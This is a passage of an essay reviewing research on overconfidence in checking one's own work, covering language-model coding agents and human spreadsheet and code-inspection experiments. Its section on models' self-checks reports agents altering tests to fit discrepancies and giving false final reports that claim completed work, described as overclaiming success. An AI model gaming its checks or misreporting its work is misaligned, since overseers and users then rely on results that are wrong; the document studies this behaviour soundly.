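*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) found that three models consistently overestimated the probability that code they had generated was secure. The study compared several ways of measuring a model's confidence, including asking the model for a figure. One of the worst was calculating confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to the words it produces. The resulting figures differed from the actual frequency of secure code by about 80 percentage points on average.

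A newer model did no better on a different kind of work. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. Its estimates averaged 62%, and it solved 10% of the problems. Letting the model choose problems by its own ratings probably widened the gap, because the problems it rated highly are also the ones it is most likely to have overrated. The estimates were still somewhat informative, since the model tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to solve.

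### Models' checks on their own code

A coding agent usually doesn't give its confidence as a percentage when it finishes a job. It runs some checks and stops when they pass, so a passed check serves as its statement of confidence. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable such passes are. They ran ten models on 89 command-line tasks, three times each. For each run, they recreated the computer's state when the agent first had a complete solution and ran the official tests on it, to compare the result with that of the agent's own first check.

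The agents checked their solutions in over 99% of cases. On average, 32% of the first solutions were right, compared with 52% of those that passed the agent's own check. Passing was therefore evidence that a solution was right, but almost half of the solutions that passed were wrong. The two figures were higher for stronger models, at 49% and 64% for GPT-5.5 and 49% and 67% for Claude Opus 4.8. Luo and colleagues used other language models to identify the checks and their outcomes. The best of these matched human labels about 87% of the time on a sample of 20 runs, so small differences between the tested models mean little.

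When a check reported a fault, it was right 93% of the time, but the checks caught only 61% of the wrong solutions (their yield). GPT-5.5 caught only 50% of its wrong solutions, while the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B caught 70%, perhaps because the weaker model makes cruder mistakes, such as programs that don't run, and the stronger model's remaining mistakes are subtler. Even so, GPT-5.5 repaired three quarters of the errors it detected and ended with 79% of tasks right, against 27% for Qwen3.5-9B. Self-checks improve the work, but they don't justify treating the result as correct.

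*EGSS* (2026) reported a similar result on 500 software-repair tasks. In 440 runs, the agent tested its own patch and revised it based on the results, but 157 of those patches (36%) were still wrong.

One reason is that the check can repeat the mistake. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed runs on engineering simulations. In 71 of them, the program and the agent's calculation to check it shared the same untested assumption or error. A student who calculated the wall's labour cost for one worker instead of two would make this kind of mistake by checking it against a hand calculation that also has one worker. In another 30 runs, the agent found a discrepancy and changed the test, or its interpretation of the result, to fit. In 15, it changed the program after testing and submitted it without checking again.

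Tests can also be too easy to pass. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked models to write verifiers, which are programs that decide whether a solution to a task is acceptable. One verifier rejected any change to a certain kind of file, although the task allowed such changes. The agent had tested it on one good solution and one bad one, and it classified both correctly. But the good solution didn't change that kind of file, so neither this test nor more of the same sort could reveal the error.

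Mistakes can persist even when there are several chances to find them. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents add a series of features to the same code, so later work was built on top of any early error. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and fixed it in 34 of those, so noticing the error was harder than fixing it. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with the agent's own tests still failing, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or to a problem that was already there.

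Like the checks that Luo and colleagues studied, agents' final reports are more reliable when they admit failure than when they claim success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' reports with records of what the agents had done. Nine reports contradicted the records, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the records. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after users challenged them, and 69% of these overstated success. The sample includes only errors that were exposed, so it can't show how common such errors are.

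A model may falsely report success without having misjudged its code. The same paper suggests that training may reward answers that announce completion, because accurate self-reporting is harder to score. If so, a model could write "all tests pass" for reasons that have little to do with any estimate of whether the code is right. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in GPT-5.6's coding work, and that Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on false claims of completion.

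### Their own code and other models' code

There is some evidence that models are lenient towards their own code. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models were worse at telling correct from faulty patches when they rated code they had just written in the same conversation. If models were lenient only towards their own code, the remedy would be to have a different model review it.

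Leniency toward their own code doesn't explain most of the models' overconfidence, however. On a sample of 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini rate each other's patches as well as their own. Both models rated GPT's patches higher. GPT gave its own an average 74% chance of working and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. GPT's patches did work more often in the main experiment, but all four averages were far too high, including those for the other model's patches.

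Apparent self-recognition may also be a side effect of style. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested whether models could pick out their own solutions to Python problems. Most tended to choose the longer solution, so models that write at length seemed to recognise their own work, while concise ones did worse than chance. One model, Claude Haiku, clearly preferred its own code, but length and style largely accounted for that too.

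The practical way to test a model's review of its own code is to see whether a second model finds and fixes more errors. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each wrote solutions to programming problems, then reviewed their own solutions and each other's.

| Author | Reviewer | Failed solutions fixed | Working solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
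| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 improved its own solutions considerably when it reviewed them, and Claude's review improved them only slightly more. Claude's solutions were better to begin with, and GPT-5.5's review made them worse overall. The result depended more on which models were involved than on whether a model was reviewing its own work.

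*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) likewise found that a model reviewing its own code did no worse than a different model, scoring 40.7% against 37.2%. On documents, the different model did much better, scoring 42.1% against 24.5%. The scores combine the share of real errors a reviewer finds with the share of its complaints that are justified. The two kinds of reviewer found partly different errors, so combining one review of each kind covered 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the same model.

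## What authors find when they check their own work

When Luo and colleagues tested coding agents, the agents' own checks caught 61% of their wrong solutions. Students who rechecked their own spreadsheets in Panko's 1996 wall experiment did much worse. Most of them got 20 minutes of instruction in debugging spreadsheets and then got their own sheets back to debug. Panko did not tell them whether their sheets contained errors. Of the 27 students with faulty sheets, 19 took part in the recheck. Six of the others were in a class that had no chance to recheck its work, and two had missed the instruction.

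Panko reports that three of the 19 students (16%) corrected their spreadsheets, 12 changed nothing, and the "remaining 5" made changes but still got a wrong answer. These counts add up to 20. The three seems right because it matches his 16%, so either 11 students changed nothing or only four made changes and failed, but the discrepancy makes little difference to the result. Two of the students who made changes and failed had started with two errors each; one fixed a single error, and the other ended up with three.

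No student with a correct sheet changed anything, so everyone who made a change had an error to find, though most of them failed to remove it. Leaving a sheet unchanged was much weaker evidence that it was correct, because most students with faulty sheets also changed nothing. The 16% is only a rough figure, since three successes in 19 are compatible with a true success rate between about 3% and 40%.

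Of the 30 errors in the original sheets, 17 were omissions, where the sheet lacked something it should have contained. In 11 of these, the student had forgotten the second member of the crew. The other 13 were logic errors, such as a wrong formula. Nine of those were unique to one student, so a list of common mistakes would not have helped much with them. Panko found no mistyped numbers, although he estimated that the 72 sheets held 864 cells with plain numbers in them. People do mistype numbers, so the students had probably caught such slips as they worked. The errors left for the debugging phase were therefore the kinds that students had already failed to notice.

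In a 1984 study of people solving statistics problems, Allwood found that participants did not often leave things out but seldom noticed when they had, so omissions made up a disproportionate share of the errors in their final answers. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reports that many errors in the same study aroused no suspicion. People caught a good number of these anyway because they sometimes paused to go over their recent calculations for no particular reason, but this routine checking still missed many errors.

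Omissions also explain why sources give different figures for Brown and Gould's nine developers. According to Panko, the 44% figure ignores omissions and the 63% figure counts them, so the 63% is a share of spreadsheets after all. A total that leaves out a cost is as wrong as one with an arithmetic error, so the 63% is the better comparison for the developers' confidence. Their overconfidence was therefore probably nearer 40 points than 20.

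### Checking someone else's spreadsheet

People find more errors when researchers plant them in someone else's spreadsheet than when they check their own. In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance*, Galletta, Abraham and colleagues (1993) asked 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students to look for up to two errors in each of six small spreadsheets. The errors were simple and conspicuous, but the participants found only about 55% of them. The accountants found more of the accounting errors than the students. People with a lot of spreadsheet experience worked faster than novices but found no more formula errors.

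Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996), in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, had 113 MBA students look for eight errors in a one-page spreadsheet. The students found about half. Those who worked from a printed copy found more than those on a screen, but took longer. Students who could see the formulas did no better than those who saw only the numbers, which suggests that many were judging whether the results looked plausible rather than working through the calculations.

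Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, borrowed a more disciplined method from software companies, in which inspectors search all the code for errors and then meet to combine their findings. Sixty students each inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, and Panko took steps to stop them from hurrying. They found 63% of the errors on average and were overconfident about how well they had done. They then met in 20 groups of three to inspect the sheet again, and the groups' lists contained 83% of the errors.

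The meetings only pooled errors that members had already found alone, and one group dropped an error that a member had reported. If all the errors had been equally hard and the three members had missed them independently, pooling would have caught about 95% (1 − 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37). The groups caught only 83%, so the members often missed the same errors. The groups' advantage over individuals was greatest for the hardest kinds of error.

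In nine experiments with spreadsheets, more than 1,000 participants altogether found an average of 60% of the errors, but some errors are much harder to find than others. In a 2004 study that Panko describes, Anderson had experienced spreadsheet developers look for 14 planted errors. The three hardest were each found by fewer than 10% of the developers, and even the simplest by fewer than 60%. Nobody found all 14. How well an author's check works therefore depends a great deal on which errors the author has made.

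### Are one's own errors harder to see?

The students in the wall experiment corrected 16% of their faulty sheets, while people who checked other people's sheets found half or more of the errors. Panko had expected this because he thought the way of thinking that led a student into an error might also keep the student from noticing it later. He also pointed out that students' sheets are often badly laid out, with units sold, price and revenue in a single cell, whereas the sheets in Galletta's experiments were easy to read.

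He may be right, but the comparison can't prove it. Nobody assigned students at random to check either their own sheet or someone else's, and the experiments differ in other ways that would produce the same result. Researchers choose which errors to plant, and the 1993 experiment used simple ones. The errors in a student's own finished sheet are those that remain after the student corrected the easy ones while building it, so they could be hard for anybody to find.

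The people in the other experiments also had good reason to expect errors, since their whole task was to find them. A student in the wall experiment who found none could reasonably conclude that the sheet was right, as most students' sheets were.

Galletta and Panko's later study counted the errors that people found, but the wall experiment's 16% (three of the 19 students) counts sheets that students found to be wrong and then corrected. If everyone who changed something had noticed a real problem, seven of the 19 (37%) noticed one. If the true rate of noticing were 50%, as in the second of Galletta's experiments, seven or fewer of 19 students would notice a problem about 18% of the time by chance, and three or fewer only about 0.2% of the time. The evidence that students are worse at repairing their own sheets than other people are at spotting planted errors is therefore strong, but the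 evidence that they notice less is weak.

In support of his expectation, Panko remarked in 1996 that people seem to have more trouble proofreading their own typing than other people's, but he cited no study. In the proofreading experiments he collected later, people caught 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones, but the experiments did not compare people checking their own work with people checking someone else's.

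A direct test would randomly assign each of a set of faulty spreadsheets to be checked by its author or by another student, with the same time and instructions. Researchers have run direct comparisons with language models, and found that a model reviewed its own code about as well as a different model did, but was much worse at reviewing its own documents. People may differ from models, but the result is a reason not to assume that authors are at an equal disadvantage with every kind of work.

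### What people who check programs think they have found

Myers (1978), in *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections*, had 59 highly experienced professionals look for errors in one small program, using seven methods. Reading through the code as a group worked as well as testing it on a computer. In the most effective methods, two people tested the program separately and then pooled their findings, much as Panko's groups did 20 years later. Some people found far more errors than others, so a method's average doesn't reliably predict how many one person will find.

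According to summaries of the experiments on code, a person inspecting code alone finds a smaller share of the errors than a person inspecting a spreadsheet alone. Panko put the share for code at 20% to 40% in 2016, based on a set of studies that included Myers's, although in 1996 he had summed up an overlapping set as "about half". *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) describes one of these studies in more detail. Individuals caught 23% of the planted errors, teams of three caught 44%, and the best team caught 63%.

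Most of these experiments had people check code that someone else had written. Measuring the yield of programmers' reviews of their own code requires counting the errors each review caught and then waiting for the rest to turn up. If a review catches six errors and later testing finds four more, the measured yield is 60%. If two more errors are still hidden, the true yield is 50%, so this method overstates how well the reviewer did. Programmers who follow Watts Humphrey's Personal Software Process keep detailed records of their work so that they can compare their intuitions with the facts. Panko reports that the results are typically a shock, which suggests that most programmers had overestimated the quality of their work.

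Authors can allow for the faults a check is likely to miss if they can judge how well it works. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1987) compared three ways of checking a program, using 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students: reading the code closely; functional testing, which works from a description of what the program should do; and structural testing, in which the tester tries to make every statement in the program run. The professionals found the most faults by reading, about 1.2 more per program than with the two kinds of testing. The participants had believed that testing would do better.

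The participants were better at judging how well they had done on a particular program. After each session, Basili and Selby asked the professionals to estimate what percentage of the faults they had found. According to Selby (1985), as quoted in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich, 1999), these estimates had a correlation of 0.57 with the actual percentages, and 0.79 when the professionals had read the code. People who had found more faults therefore tended to give higher estimates, which is evidence of good resolution but not of good calibration, because the 0.79 would be the same if every reader had overestimated by 20 points.

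El Emam and colleagues then tested whether the estimates were right on average. Thirty engineers at Bosch Telecom in Germany each inspected one of three pieces of code using a checklist. The researchers had put defects into the code, mostly ones the company had found and fixed before. Each engineer then estimated what share of the defects they had found, which implies an estimate of the total. For example, an engineer who finds 15 defects and thinks they are 75% of the total is estimating that there are 20. The median error in these implied totals was zero.

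The best evidence that people don't always overrate their own checking comes from El Emam and colleagues. The engineers they studied were unbiased as a group in estimating how many defects the code had, but many individuals were some way off, and a quarter put the total at least 25% too low. Suppose a program has 20 defects, and an engineer finds 12 but thinks that is 80% of them. The engineer would then put the total at 15, which is 25% too low, and expect three defects to be left when there are eight. El Emam and colleagues recommended using such estimates to decide whether to inspect code a second time, but they compared this only with never inspecting a second time, which is an easy policy to beat.

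The engineers also had an advantage over a spreadsheet author. Their job was to find defects in code, and they were estimating how many they had missed, whereas an author who rechecks a sheet doesn't know whether it contains any errors. An author who finds none may conclude either that the sheet is right or that the check was poor, and most people will prefer the first explanation.

Inexperienced testers can misjudge which of their techniques worked best. Vegas, Riofrío and colleagues (2024), in *On (Mis)Perceptions of Testing Effectiveness*, trained final-year computing students in Madrid in two testing techniques and a code-reading technique. The students then applied each technique to a different program of just over 200 lines, with seven planted faults. Afterwards, 23 students said which technique had found them the most faults, and 11 were wrong. On average, the technique these 11 named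 had found 31 percentage points fewer of the faults than their best one.

Guessing would give the right answer about a third of the time, so 12 right answers out of 23 is only slightly better, and the sample is too small to show a real difference. The question was also harder than it sounds because the students wrote their own test cases but then ran a set that the researchers had prepared, so they never saw what their own tests would have revealed. Their answers were most accurate for code reading, where they could count the faults they had reported. A second experiment gave similar results and suggested that students judged a technique by how well they thought they had applied it.

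These studies suggest that people can judge fairly well how well a check worked when they can see what it found and know that there were errors to find. An author who reruns a finished spreadsheet and sees nothing wrong has no findings to go by and doesn't know whether there are errors left to find.

### How sure an author should be after finding nothing

The wall experiment gives an estimate of how much a clean check should raise an author's confidence. Of the 72 students, 27 (37.5%) had faulty sheets. Nineteen of them rechecked their sheets, and 12 of those changed nothing. If all 27 had rechecked and the same share had changed nothing, about 17 would have been satisfied with a faulty sheet. All 45 students with correct sheets would also have been satisfied, because none of those who rechecked changed anything. About 17 of the 62 satisfied students would therefore have had faulty sheets,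 so a clean check would have lowered the chance of an error from 37.5% to about 27%.

A clean check should therefore have raised a student's confidence that the sheet was correct from about 62% to about 73%, a small improvement. With the other possible count, in which 11 students changed nothing instead of 12, the chance of an error falls to 26%. The table shows how the result depends on the check's yield, measured here as the share of faulty sheets in which it reveals a problem.

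| Yield of the check | Chance of an error after a clean check |
|---|---|
| No check | 37.5% |
| 37% (students in the wall experiment) | 27% |
| 63% (as for one inspector in Panko's 1999 experiment) | 18% |
| 83% (as for a group of three) | 9% |
| 91% | 5% |

In Panko's experiment, individuals and groups of three looked for errors planted in a single spreadsheet, so the shares they found only roughly indicate what share of faulty spreadsheets a check would expose. Still, an author who wants to be 95% sure that a wall bid is correct needs a check that exposes about 91% of faulty spreadsheets, and neither the individuals nor the groups found that large a share of the errors.

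Checking again doesn't solve the problem. If a student's second check were as good as the first and independent of it, two clean checks would reduce the chance of an error to 19%, and it would take six in a row to get below 5%. But a student who has overlooked the second member of the crew once is likely to do so again, so repeated checks by one person must help less than this. Even Panko's three inspectors, who were different people, often missed the same errors.

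Testing a spreadsheet with made-up inputs also has drawbacks. Panko (2007) argues that most people choose inputs that are likely to show that their work is correct, and that there is seldom a known right answer to compare with the result. For example, a student who doubles the length of the wall will see the cost of the bricks double, as it should, but this doesn't show whether the cost of the crew is correct.

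On harder tasks, a check that finds no errors is even weaker evidence that the work is correct. Thirty of the 35 students who built the income statement alone in 2003 got it wrong. If they had rechecked their work and noticed problems as often as the students in the wall experiment did, about 79% of those who found nothing would still have had a faulty sheet. Checking would have had to expose about 96% of the faulty sheets to bring that figure down to 18%, the students' average estimate of their chance of error. Some students may well have looked over their work before giving their estimates, but no plausible amount of checking alone could justify those estimates.

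An author who finds an error should be less confident in the sheet than one who finds none. In the wall experiment, four of the seven students who changed their sheets still had a faulty sheet afterwards, or five of eight by Panko's other count. Either way, more than half were wrong, compared with about 27% of those who would have found nothing. Seven or eight students are too few for an exact figure, but the difference makes sense, because finding an error shows that the sheet was not correct to begin with. Panko suspected in 2003 that authors draw the opposite conclusion, and that catching a few errors persuades them that they are good at catching errors and don't need a formal test.

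## Whether warnings, feedback and testing tools help

An overconfident author might become less sure, make fewer errors or start to test, but none of these changes guarantees the others. If Panko's 35 students who worked alone had all put their chance of being right at 14%, their confidence would have matched the group's accuracy, but 30 of their spreadsheets would still have been wrong. Lower confidence matters mainly because it can make testing look worthwhile. Suppose a faulty bid costs a builder $1,000 on average, and a recheck costs $100 of someone's time and corrects half of the faulty bids. An author who puts the chance of an error at 10% expects the recheck to save only $50, so skips it. At 40%, the expected saving is $200 and the recheck is worth doing.

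### A warning in bold type

In his second 2003 experiment, Panko tested whether telling students how often others had failed would lower their confidence and improve their work. He discarded the data of five of the 60 participants because they had skipped the confidence questions or he could not read their files. The other 55 each built two spreadsheets in random order, the wall bid and a harder version of the slow-cooker income statement that included a capital purchase. For 28 of these students, the instructions said in bold type that 80% of earlier students had got the income statement wrong and 40% had got the wall wrong. The other 27 got no warning. When Panko later asked a dozen students about the bold text, the seven who had received it described it correctly, and the other five said they had seen none.

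The students gave their expected error probability for each task before they started and again when they had finished.

| | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Income statement: expected error before building | 40% | 60% |
| Income statement: expected error after building | 30% | 52% |
| Income statement: spreadsheets with errors | 85% | 68% |
| Wall: expected error before building | 34% | 53% |
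| Wall: expected error after building | 31% | 34% |
| Wall: spreadsheets with errors | 52% | 46% |

Before building, the unwarned group expected a 37% chance of error on average over the two tasks, and the warned group expected 56%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008). Both groups were more confident afterwards, with averages of 31% and 43%, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.07). By then the warning had almost no effect on confidence about the wall, but there was still a gap of 22 points on the income statement.

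The warned students seem to have taken the warning as a general reason for caution, because their estimates did not follow its figures closely. Before building, they put their chance of an error at 60% on the income statement, which 80% of earlier students had failed, and at 53% on the other task, which 40% had failed. If they had repeated the earlier failure rates, they would have been 12 and 6 points away from their group's actual error rates. The estimates they gave after building were 16 and 12 points away. Still, the 16-point gap on the income statement was much smaller than the 55-point gap among students who were not warned. The unwarned students also thought the two tasks equally risky, although they failed the income statement far more often.

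The evidence that the warning reduced errors is weaker. Panko reports that the percentage of correct spreadsheets more than tripled, from 7% to 25%, but these figures are the shares of students who got both tasks right, about 2 of 27 and 7 of 28. The error rates in the table imply that 17 of the 54 individual spreadsheets (31%) were correct without the warning and 24 of 56 (43%) with it. This smaller improvement is still useful if it is real.

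Panko's test of the rise from 7% to 25% gave z = 1.78, meaning that the difference was 1.78 times its standard error. The paper's text gives the significance level as 0.40, apparently a misprint for the 0.040 in its results table. A value of 0.04 is right only for a one-sided test, which counts only chance results that favour the warning. A two-sided test, which also counts results in the opposite direction, gives about 0.08 and misses the usual 5% threshold. Panko had predicted that the warning would help, so a one-sided test is defensible, but the z-test is an approximation and is unreliable when one of the counts is as low as two.

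An exact calculation gives weaker evidence that the warning helped. Nine students got both tasks right, seven of them in the warned group. If the warning had no effect, seven or more of the nine would be in that group by chance about 8% of the time, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 14% of the time. Neither task alone showed a significant improvement, even on one-sided tests. Chance could therefore easily account for the reduction in errors, and three quarters of the warned students still had at least one faulty spreadsheet. Panko, in *Are We Overconfident in Our Understanding of Overconfidence?*, later called the reduction minimal.

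A vaguer warning had less effect on confidence in an earlier experiment. In *A Little Learning*, Fischhoff and Slovic (1978) asked people whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. Participants did little better than guessing, but their average confidence was about 67%. The researchers then told new participants that the task might well be impossible and that they could answer 50% for every drawing. Average confidence fell only to 63%, and just six of the 76 participants answered 50% throughout. The experiments differ in too many ways to show that the number in Panko's warning made it more effective. That explanation is plausible, though, because the failure rate of similar people on the same task is harder to dismiss than a remark that the task may be impossible.

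### Feedback on one's own results

Panko suggested that a better experiment would have students build a series of spreadsheets, with detailed feedback on their errors after each one. Justin Goo had studied feedback in a 2002 doctoral dissertation at the University of Hawaii, *The effect of feedback on confidence calibration in spreadsheet development*. According to Panko, overconfidence fell somewhat in Goo's experiment, but errors did not fall significantly. Panko's summary gives no numbers, so it does not show whether feedback had no effect on errors or an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

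Research on learning has had similar results. Rutherford (2016), in *Calibration of Confidence Judgments in Elementary Mathematics*, summarises earlier work as showing that training can improve calibration but that the improvement often doesn't lead to higher achievement. This is unsurprising because a student who learns that most people get the income statement wrong has reason to doubt her own, but still hasn't learned which figure to change.

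Feedback doesn't always lower confidence either. Stone and Opel compare two experiments in which researchers told people whether each answer was right. Arkes and colleagues gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who learned how badly they had done became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while the others were overconfident. Stankov and Crawford gave the same sort of feedback on a vocabulary test and overconfidence rose, presumably because people thought they were doing better than they were. Stone and Opel conclude that feedback helps when it gives people an accurate idea of their performance.

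Pulford and Colman (1997), in *Overconfidence: Feedback and Item Difficulty Effects*, asked 150 students 20 general-knowledge questions each and told half of them the right answer after every question. This had no significant effect on confidence or overconfidence. Among students who got hard questions, overconfidence was 13 to 18 points over the first ten questions and about zero over the last ten, whether or not they heard the answers. Pulford and Colman think these students could tell they were doing badly, but the last ten questions may simply have been less misleading. If Pulford and Colman are right, spreadsheet authors need outside feedback more than quiz players do, because people who can't answer a quiz question usually know it, while someone who leaves half the crew out of a bid still has a finished bid and no sense of having failed.

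Software developers routinely find out how long each job took. In *Assessing Uncertainty of Software Development Effort Estimates*, Gruschke and Jørgensen studied whether this feedback teaches developers how far to trust their time estimates. The developers estimated the hours a programming task would take, then gave the probability that the actual time would fall within 10% of the estimate, and within two wider ranges. They wrote the program, learned the result at once and went on to the next task.

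Five student developers did between 14 and 18 small tasks each. Over the first five tasks, they were 50% sure on average of landing within 10% of their estimates, and did so 16% of the time. Over the last five, they were 43% sure and did so 8% of the time, so their overconfidence went from 34 to 35 percentage points.

Ten professionals then each did five larger tasks on an existing web system. Their overconfidence about the same range fell from 49 percentage points on the first three tasks to 27 on the last two. Their confidence rose slightly, from 56% to 62%, but the gap narrowed because their estimates became more accurate, probably as they got to know the system. One professional missed the range on all five tasks, yet his confidence of hitting it rose from 60% on the first to 85% on the last.

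The interviews suggest how people can receive feedback and learn little from it. The students usually counted a task that ran five minutes over the range as a success, and they often dismissed very large overruns as exceptions. The three who showed signs of learning had mostly set their confidence by looking back at earlier results, such as how often they had been inside the range. The two who went mainly by feel showed fewer signs of learning. Five people are too few to establish that the method made the difference, and confidence in a time estimate differs from confidence that a program is correct. Still, the students had much better conditions for learning than most spreadsheet authors, who may never find out that a sheet was wrong.

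Experience alone does not seem to make experts well calibrated. Panko contrasts expert bridge players, who analyse the result of every hand and judge their chances well, with blackjack dealers, who see many hands but do not need to analyse them and are no better calibrated at blackjack than anyone else.

### Training calibration and training resolution

Training can also target people's probability estimates directly. In an experiment that Stone and Opel describe, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave participants 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions and, after each session, discussed with them how their stated probabilities compared with their results. Almost all of the improvement in calibration came after the first session. However, the experiment had only 12 participants, all acquaintances of the researchers, and the improvement carried over to some other tasks but not all.

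Stone and Opel tested whether the same training would improve both calibration and resolution. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked how likely each was to come from the later of two periods. The students judged 100 slides, spent about 45 minutes in one of three groups, and then judged another 100. One group got a graph comparing their stated probabilities with their results, along with advice such as avoiding extreme answers. Another heard a lecture on art history. The third did an unrelated task. Half of the slides were hard, and the table gives the results for these.

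| | Right before | Right after | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on calibration | 56% | 58% | 19 points | 11 points |
| Art-history lecture | 57% | 71% | 18 points | 18 points |
| Neither | 58% | 60% | 19 points | 17 points |

Feedback on calibration made students less overconfident, mainly because they claimed certainty less often, but it did not improve their resolution. The lecture improved both their answers and their resolution but did not change their overconfidence overall. On the easy slides, it raised overconfidence from 4 points to 11, even though the students got more answers right. Stone and Opel suspect that the lecturer presented the features of each period as firmer rules than they were, so students thought they had learned more than they had.

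If the same holds for spreadsheets, a course in building them could produce authors who make fewer errors but overrate their work more. Training only in calibration could make their average confidence match their results, but it would not help anyone choose which sheets to recheck. Stone and Opel recommend both kinds of training. This would be difficult in practice, because an author might take years to build 100 spreadsheets, and someone would have to find out which ones were right, whereas Stone and Opel had 100 judgements from each student within half an hour.

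Shorter and more realistic training may also work. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the training took less than half an hour and modestly reduced overconfidence. The study was exploratory and used statistical matching to make the students comparable, so it is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment.

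A method that takes less effort is to ask people why they might be wrong. In a 1980 study that Pulford and Colman review, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had people write down every reason they could think of for and against each possible answer. This reduced overconfidence but did not improve accuracy. Writing one reason for the answer, or one for and one against, had no effect. Kaddour and colleagues similarly told language models to look for bugs, which also reduced overconfidence without clearly improving resolution.

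Just raising the subject doesn't seem to be enough for programmers. The developers in the study by Mousavi and colleagues knew that the researchers would judge security, and most still overrated their code. They were not told how often earlier developers had failed, the information that changed the estimates of Panko's students.

### Getting authors to check

Panko could not measure whether warning students made them more likely to test their spreadsheets, which may be the most useful effect a warning could have. The nearest evidence comes from a different task, in which the psychologists Sieck and Arkes asked people to judge from five facts whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. Participants could see the prediction of a statistical equation that was right 77% of the time, but they seldom looked at it. They were highly overconfident and did worse than the equation.

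In two experiments, telling participants the right answers or how well calibrated they were did not reduce their overconfidence. In a third, a stronger form of feedback on calibration did reduce it, and participants then relied more on the equation and made better judgements. This is good evidence that overconfidence can keep people from using available help. However, the equation was unusually easy to use because it supplied an answer, whereas testing a spreadsheet is slow and tedious and may only reveal more work to do.

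Authors who are sure a spreadsheet is correct have little reason to run tools that look for errors in it. Thorne and colleagues point out that the many programs for auditing formulas all work on formulas that someone has already written. They propose having people give examples instead of writing formulas, which avoids the problem of overconfidence because it doesn't depend on authors doubting their work.

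A tool can also leave an author overconfident. Suppose a program could find every logic error in the wall spreadsheets but none of the omissions, such as the missing crew member, because a formula for one worker is still valid. Of the 72 sheets in Panko's 1996 experiment, it would pass the 45 correct ones and between 14 and 17 faulty ones. About a quarter of the sheets that passed would be wrong, compared with 37.5% of all the sheets before the check. An author who took a clean report to mean that the sheet was correct would still be overconfident by about 25 percentage points.

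Panko argued in 2016 that organisations should reject any method of reducing errors that nobody has rigorously proven safe and effective, and that they most need far more testing. Warnings don't meet his standard, though they take almost no effort and may do some good. According to Panko, testing takes 30% to 50% of the resources in commercial software development. To match that, a spreadsheet that took ten hours to build would need another four to ten hours of testing. Other people should do much of this testing, since even careful inspectors working alone miss over a third of the errors.

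An organisation can require inspections by other people without waiting for its authors to become less confident. The inspections would also regularly show authors the errors that others found in work they had believed was finished, and Panko thinks this kind of feedback keeps software developers testing.

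## Why authors feel sure

Students in Panko's second experiment grew more confident in their work as they built it. On average, they put their chance of an error at 49% before they started and 38% when they had finished, and a shift that consistent is very unlikely to be chance. Panko had predicted this shift, arguing that people catch some of their errors as they work and come away with a better opinion of their own skill. Several other proposed causes of overconfidence could operate alongside this one, and some have much better evidence than others.

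### Catching errors along the way

The evidence that narrow escapes increase confidence comes from a study of ships' officers. Habberley, Shaddick and Taylor observed skilled watch officers in a simulator and found that they regularly came dangerously close to other vessels. When their avoiding action worked, the officers became more confident in their skill, even though they had created the danger themselves.

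In Panko's experiment, students who got no warning expected errors in 37% of their sheets before building and made them in 69%, so they were overconfident by 32 points before they had caught any errors. That gap grew by only six points while they built the sheets. The warned students expected errors in 56% of their sheets and made them in 57%, so they were almost exactly right on average, though too optimistic about the income statement and too pessimistic about the wall. By the time they finished, they were overconfident by 14 points. Something during building can evidently create overconfidence where there was none, but it accounts for only about a sixth of the unwarned students' final overconfidence.

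Panko did not count the errors that students corrected, so something other than the corrections may have raised their confidence. A sheet that looks finished might be enough. One of the language models that Kaddour and colleagues tested became much more confident of success just from reading a plausible patch. Recording keystrokes, as Brown and Gould did, would help test this. If students who corrected nothing gained as much confidence as students who corrected several mistakes, Panko's explanation would be wrong.

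### Errors that never come to light

A lack of feedback makes authors overconfident rather than just uncertain, because they count undetected errors as successes. A builder who leaves half the crew out of a bid for a wall, for example, may never find out why the job lost money. Suppose an author builds 20 budgets, ten of them are wrong, and colleagues notice one of the ten. The author remembers 19 successes and one failure, and might sincerely put the chance of an error in the next budget at 5% when it is really 50%.

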